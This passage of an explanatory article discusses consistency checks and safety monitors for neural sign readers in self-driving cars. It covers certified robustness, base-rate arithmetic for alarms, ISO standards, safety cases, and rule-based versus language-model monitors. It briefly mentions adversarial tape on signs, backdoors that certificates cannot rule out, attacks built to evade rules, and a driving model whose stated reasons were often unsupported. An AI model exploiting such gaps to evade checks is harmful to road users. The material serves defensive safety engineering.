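When the noise was strong enough for the alteration, the rules helped most against the smallest alterations. They helped much more when the noise was too weak. With a noise strength of 0.25 and alterations of up to 1.00, the network alone had a certified accuracy of 0%, and the system with rules had 49.2%. This matters if an engineer has underestimated the attacker. Because smoothing relies on random samples, each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. Each took about 5.4 seconds to compute, which is fine for a laboratory test but too slow for a moving car.

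Even the largest of these alterations is tiny compared with tape. Turning one white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73. McAfee's strip covered far more than one pixel, so none of these certificates, which cover faint changes spread over the whole image, would apply to it. Defences against tape and stickers need certificates for patches instead.

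In CARE, Zhang and colleagues speed up the reasoning step by replacing the exact calculation with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected facts and learns to approximate the Markov logic result. The computation grows in proportion to the number of rules instead of doubling with each new fact. The researchers then smooth the detectors and reasoning together, as if they were one classifier, so the reasoning doesn't need to be certified separately. The approximation doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the certificate applies to the approximate system that runs.

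| Task | Size of alteration | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Words of handwritten-style characters | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

The gain on road signs is only about one percentage point. The earlier method already did well there, which left less room for improvement. The rules for the other tasks may also carry more information. An animal has many attributes that distinguish it from other animals, and most of a word's letters are often enough to determine the rest, but speed limit signs all share the same shape and colours.

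Later work tries to verify such systems formally. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* cites a method by Manginas and colleagues for verifying probabilistic neurosymbolic models against input changes of limited size. Such a proof covers only changes to the input of an already trained model. It does not rule out a backdoor, because a visible patch can exceed the size limit, and the model may respond to it as the attacker trained it to.

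## Judging whether the check makes the system safer

To find out whether a consistency check reduces a car's accidents, engineers have to measure how the check changes the car's driving, including on the many occasions when the network was right. A certificate can prove that no small alteration to an image will change the system's answer, but not that the car will have fewer accidents with the check than without it.

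### What to measure

Four things matter most: the share of dangerous errors that the check catches, the number of false alarms per hour or kilometre, the delay before an alarm, and what happens after the car responds. Benchmark accuracy and AUROC measure none of them. Both count every error equally, but mistaking a stop sign for a 30 sign is worse than mistaking a 30 sign for a 20, as Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. A set of still images also can't be used to measure false alarms per hour or kilometre, the delay before an alarm, or the effects of the car's response.

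Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that include the response. Let *S* be the average safety score of a system and *M* the average score for getting its job done:

$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{with check}} - S_{\text{without}}$$
$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect network}} - S_{\text{with check}}$$
$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with check}}$$

They tried these measures on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of image damage.

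The monitor looked good or bad depending on whether the team counted errors or accidents. It caught about three quarters of the detector's errors when scored frame by frame, with an availability cost of only 0.065. When scored by what happened to the car, it prevented about four out of eight accidents, with an availability cost of 0.8. The second figure is so high partly because the simulated car never moved again after an alarm, so one false alarm ended the run. A car that slowed down and then continued would lose much less availability.

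Outcome tests also need a fair comparison. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes a safety monitor for a navigation system. When the researchers reran 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided a collision in 82. But they had not yet run a control test with the same braking at moments without an alarm. If braking at almost any earlier moment would also have prevented the collisions, the result is weaker evidence that the monitor's alarms are useful.

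### How many alarms are real

Suppose a network makes a million readings, of which 0.5% are wrong. A check catches 60% of the wrong readings and falsely flags 1% of the correct ones.

| | Readings | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct | 995,000 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 12,950 |

Only 23% of the alarms are real, even though the check accepts 99% of correct readings, because correct readings far outnumber wrong ones. If a car passes 40 signs an hour and makes one reading per sign, it has a false alarm about every two and a half hours and a real one about every eight hours.

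In general, if *q* is the share of readings that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong readings that the check catches and *f* the share of correct readings that it flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)f}$$

The next table keeps the same check and changes only how often the network is wrong.

| Wrong readings | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
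| 5% | 30,000 | 9,500 | 76% |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 9,950 | 23% |
| 0.05% | 300 | 9,995 | 2.9% |
| 0.005% | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

When the network is more accurate, a larger share of the same check's alarms are therefore false. If 0.05% of readings are wrong, the check can flag only about 0.03% of correct readings for half of its alarms to be real. Rules as loose as "no city street has a limit of 85 mph" might meet this limit, but a set of five attribute detectors that flags almost 10% of correct signs does not.

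Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, found a similar pattern with a driving model that gives a written reason for each path it plans. Their monitors flagged paths that did not match the stated reason. Of 100 paths, nine were unsafe. The best monitor flagged seven of these but also 18 of the 91 safe paths, so 28% of the paths it flagged were unsafe. People who labelled the same mismatches by hand did no better, at 27%, because many mismatches were harmless.

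### Weighing errors by harm

A low share of real alarms can be acceptable if the errors are serious and false alarms do little harm. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 wrong readings are dangerous, such as reading 80 on a street with a limit of 30, and that each does 100 times as much harm as one of the 4,500 minor errors. The table compares two checks that each catch 3,000 errors and raise 9,950 false alarms. It assumes that the car's response to a real alarm prevents all the harm from that error.

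| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors caught | 450 | 50 |
| Minor errors caught | 2,550 | 2,950 |
| Share of total harm prevented | 87% | 15% |
| Highest acceptable cost of a false alarm, in minor errors | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Checks A and B each catch 60% of errors, and 23% of each check's alarms are real. But check A is worth having even if a false alarm does four times as much harm as a minor error, while check B is worth having only if a false alarm does less harm than a minor error.

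*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for simulated robot arms. When a monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and started its task again. Even a monitor that noticed every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before the restarts took more time than they saved. Real monitors passed the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 cases, but when the study compared using a monitor with never intervening, none passed in any of 15 cases.

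The limit of 2.0% to 3.3% does not apply to cars, because a failed attempt in these tests only wasted time, whereas preventing a collision justifies many needless alarms. But the experiment shows that a monitor can detect failures well and still make the system worse.

### When several frames must agree

An engineer can reduce false alarms by requiring the check to flag a sign in two consecutive frames. How much this helps depends on why the flags occur. The table applies the original rates to a million signs.

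| Alarm rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3,000 | 9,950 | 23% |
| Two frames, independent flags | 1,800 | 100 | 95% |
| Two frames, flags that always repeat | 3,000 | 9,950 | 23% |

False flags from glare or motion blur may be close to independent between frames, but those from an old map will repeat in every frame, so waiting for a second frame only adds delay. A real system will have both kinds, and engineers can measure the mix by counting how often a false flag recurs in the next frame.

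Yu and colleagues tried the two-flag rule on 92 of their cases. False alarms fell from 16 to 2, but mismatches caught also fell, from 22 to 15. Independent flags would have caused a smaller loss. The loss was presumably greater because the driving model makes a new plan at each step, and the previous plan may have been fine. A road sign doesn't change between frames, so the rule might lose fewer real alarms in a sign check.

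### What the standards require

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) notes that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. The standard still covers their mistakes because it deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. A speed limit sign altered with tape may be an unknown hazard until someone tests it. A record of rule violations can help engineers find such cases.

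ISO/PAS 8800 is specifically about AI in road vehicles. ISO (2024) published it in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it includes monitoring how AI behaves and performs while the vehicle is in use. The contents list of a draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has sections on technical safety measures during operation, collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument.

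*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* observes that ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives but leaves the choice of mechanism to engineers. The specification therefore gives manufacturers a reason to monitor a network but does not require them to use logical rules. It also does not set an acceptable error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI. The paper argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves under certain conditions.

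### The April 2026 risk assessment

Pavlitska and colleagues combined two established methods to assess the risks of neural networks in driving. The method from the functional safety standard ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could regain control. The method from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates a threat by its impact and how feasible the attack is.

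One of the five weaknesses they assessed is lack of plausibility, meaning that a network can be confident in an output that violates physical laws or common sense, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. The hazard is that the car reacts to something that isn't there. The resulting safety goal is to apply plausibility checks to perception outputs, so this formal risk analysis directly supports consistency checks.

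The support is weaker than it sounds, though. The team considers the safety impact of implausible outputs relatively low and the security risk higher, because an attacker could exploit them. But in the threat table, the team rates such an attack as hard to carry out because it is "detectable if monitored". That rating assumes a monitor, so it can't show how dangerous the car would be without one. The team acknowledges that it based all the ratings on its own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

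An altered speed limit sign fits better under lack of robustness, another of the five weaknesses, because 85 mph is a possible limit on some roads. The assessment rates the robustness threats as high risk and recommends measures such as adversarial training and attack detection. An engineer using this assessment to justify a speed cap rule should therefore cite the robustness hazard as well as the plausibility goal.

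### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through part of one for a stop sign detector. Engineers start with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then estimate how many stop signs the car will pass, how many frames it needs to recognise one and the distance it needs to stop. In the example, they arrive at a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

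A second requirement limits false detections, since a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The network may report a stop sign in fewer than 1% of the frames that don't contain one. At 30 frames per second, a network that barely met this requirement could still report a false stop sign in almost 18 frames a minute, so the part of the car that decides when to brake has to combine evidence from several frames. Judging a per-frame score therefore requires knowing how the car combines frames to decide when to brake.

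The same approach works for a rule that rejects readings above 70 km/h in town. The hazard must be specific, such as the car adopting a limit at least 30 km/h above the true one and accelerating. "The network misreads a sign" is too vague because it includes errors that make the car slow down.

Engineers then need to know how much of the hazard the rule covers. The eight GTSRB limits allow 18 errors in which a true town limit of 20, 30, 50, 60 or 70 is read as at least 30 km/h too high. The rule catches 13 of them. It misses a 20 read as 50, 60 or 70 and a 30 read as 60 or 70, which are the errors most likely to matter outside a school. These are counts of possible errors, so the safety case must also include how often each one occurs, including under attacks designed to evade the rule.

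The argument usually depends on the network and the check rarely failing together, and showing this takes a lot of data. If engineers test *n* independent, representative signs and find no joint failure, they can be 95% confident that the true joint failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that both fail on fewer than one sign in 100,000, they would need to test about 300,000 signs without a joint failure.

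The safety case must also cover what the car does after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues evaluated a monitor for emergency drone landings that correctly rejected 80.5% of unsafe landing areas. But when they scored the place where the drone finally landed, the safety gain was only 0.108, because the monitor sometimes rejected good areas when there were few others. A speed limit check would make the equivalent mistake if it rejected the lower limit at roadworks and kept the old one.

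Finally, the safety case should name the person or team that keeps the rules current with changes in the law and in local signs, and list the tests they repeat after a change.

### Accident records and ignored warnings

Gilpin and Ilievski note in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* that after a crash, insurers and police want to know what happened, who is responsible and why. A consistency check can record, for example, that the camera read 85, the map listed a town street, the reading broke the speed cap rule, and the car kept a limit of 35. An investigator can compare each of these entries with the actual sign, road and law, but can test much less if a neural monitor records only an anomaly score of 0.93.

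*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor whose records link each safety goal to a formal rule, the verdict on that rule and an audit log. An investigator still has to find out whether the reading, the map or the rule was wrong.

Warnings to the driver are harder to justify, because drivers can switch them off. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, 46% of drivers said they turned off speed assist at least some of the time, more than for any other safety feature. Of the more than 500 truck drivers covered in ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*, 16% switched off speed assistance and 56% switched off lane keeping. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* lists false alarms and constant beeping among the reasons drivers switch such systems off.

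False alarms only partly explain why drivers turn assistance systems off. According to a press release from Which?, most people who disabled speed assist said they didn't need it. About a third of the German truck drivers had received no instruction in using their systems. The surveys covered whole assistance systems, so they don't show how drivers would react to a consistency check.

A check can reduce the number of bad warnings. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) quotes an engineer at Thatcham Research who wants cars to filter out readings that are not recognised speed limits in the relevant country. This is a permitted-values rule, and it can reject a reading without alerting the driver.

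A system can use different thresholds for recording a violation and for warning the driver. With a strict threshold, Yu and colleagues' best type of monitor caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches, but 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct. They suggest this setting for disruptive responses, such as switching to a fallback manoeuvre. With a loose threshold, the monitor caught at least 88% of mismatches, but most of its alarms were false, which is acceptable for a log that people review later.

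### Rules compared with stronger models

The case against hand-written rules is that they stay brittle while networks keep improving. Gilpin and Ilievski give the example of a family of geese crossing the road, which may not fit an existing rule about animals. A vision-language model could consider the sign, the road and the roadworks together without anyone listing the exceptions. Once networks make very few mistakes, most alarms from a fixed set of rules will be false, as the base-rate table shows.

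A check can be useful even if it is less accurate than the network it checks. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors and a simple rule catches 300 of them. A second network, though much more accurate than the rule, might catch only 100 because it learned from similar images and repeats the other 900 errors. Zheng and colleagues argue for independently checking the outputs of large models wherever engineers can formally state what counts as correct. That includes legal speed limits but not instructions such as "drive considerately".

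Gilpin and Ilievski suggest using explicit reasoning only when the neural network is uncertain or the situation is out of scope. This would save effort but miss confident errors, so a rule that needs little computation should still run on every reading.

Yu and colleagues directly compared a rule-based monitor with monitors that use an AI model, although their experiment did not involve reading signs. The rule-based monitor used a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate the driving model's reason into actions, and fixed thresholds to translate the planned path into actions. The other monitors used an AI model to judge whether the reason matched the path. The table shows the versions that also received lane positions from a map. The last column is the distance a car covers at 50 km/h during a typical check.

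| Monitor | F1 | Median time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no lane data | 0.38 | 0.002 s | 3 cm |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 30.5 s | 424 m |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 3.75 s | 52 m |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | not measured | not measured |

The models were clearly better at this task. The slower ones would be of little use for a stop sign 80 metres away, but Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, was nearly fast enough to check all ten plans the car makes each second.

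Part of the models' advantage came from the map's lane data, without which they scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with lane data than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. The rule-based monitor did not receive lane data, so the experiment doesn't show how well rules would do with the same information. The task also suited language models because the same manoeuvre can be described in many ways, a difficulty that doesn't arise when comparing the number 85 with a legal maximum.

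The study also gives a reason not to replace a record of broken rules with a model's own explanations. Of the driving model's 150 written explanations, 50 were unreliable, and 43 of those contained claims that the scene did not support, such as that a car was ahead when it was in the next lane.

Rules and models can also work in sequence. In the original example, the rules flag 12,950 of a million readings, so a slower model would review only 1.3% of them. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, 2,700 real and 995 false alarms would remain, making 73% of them real. The model would not review the 2,000 wrong readings that broke no rule. A review that takes four seconds is too slow to help with the sign ahead but fast enough to choose which of the day's violations an engineer should look at.
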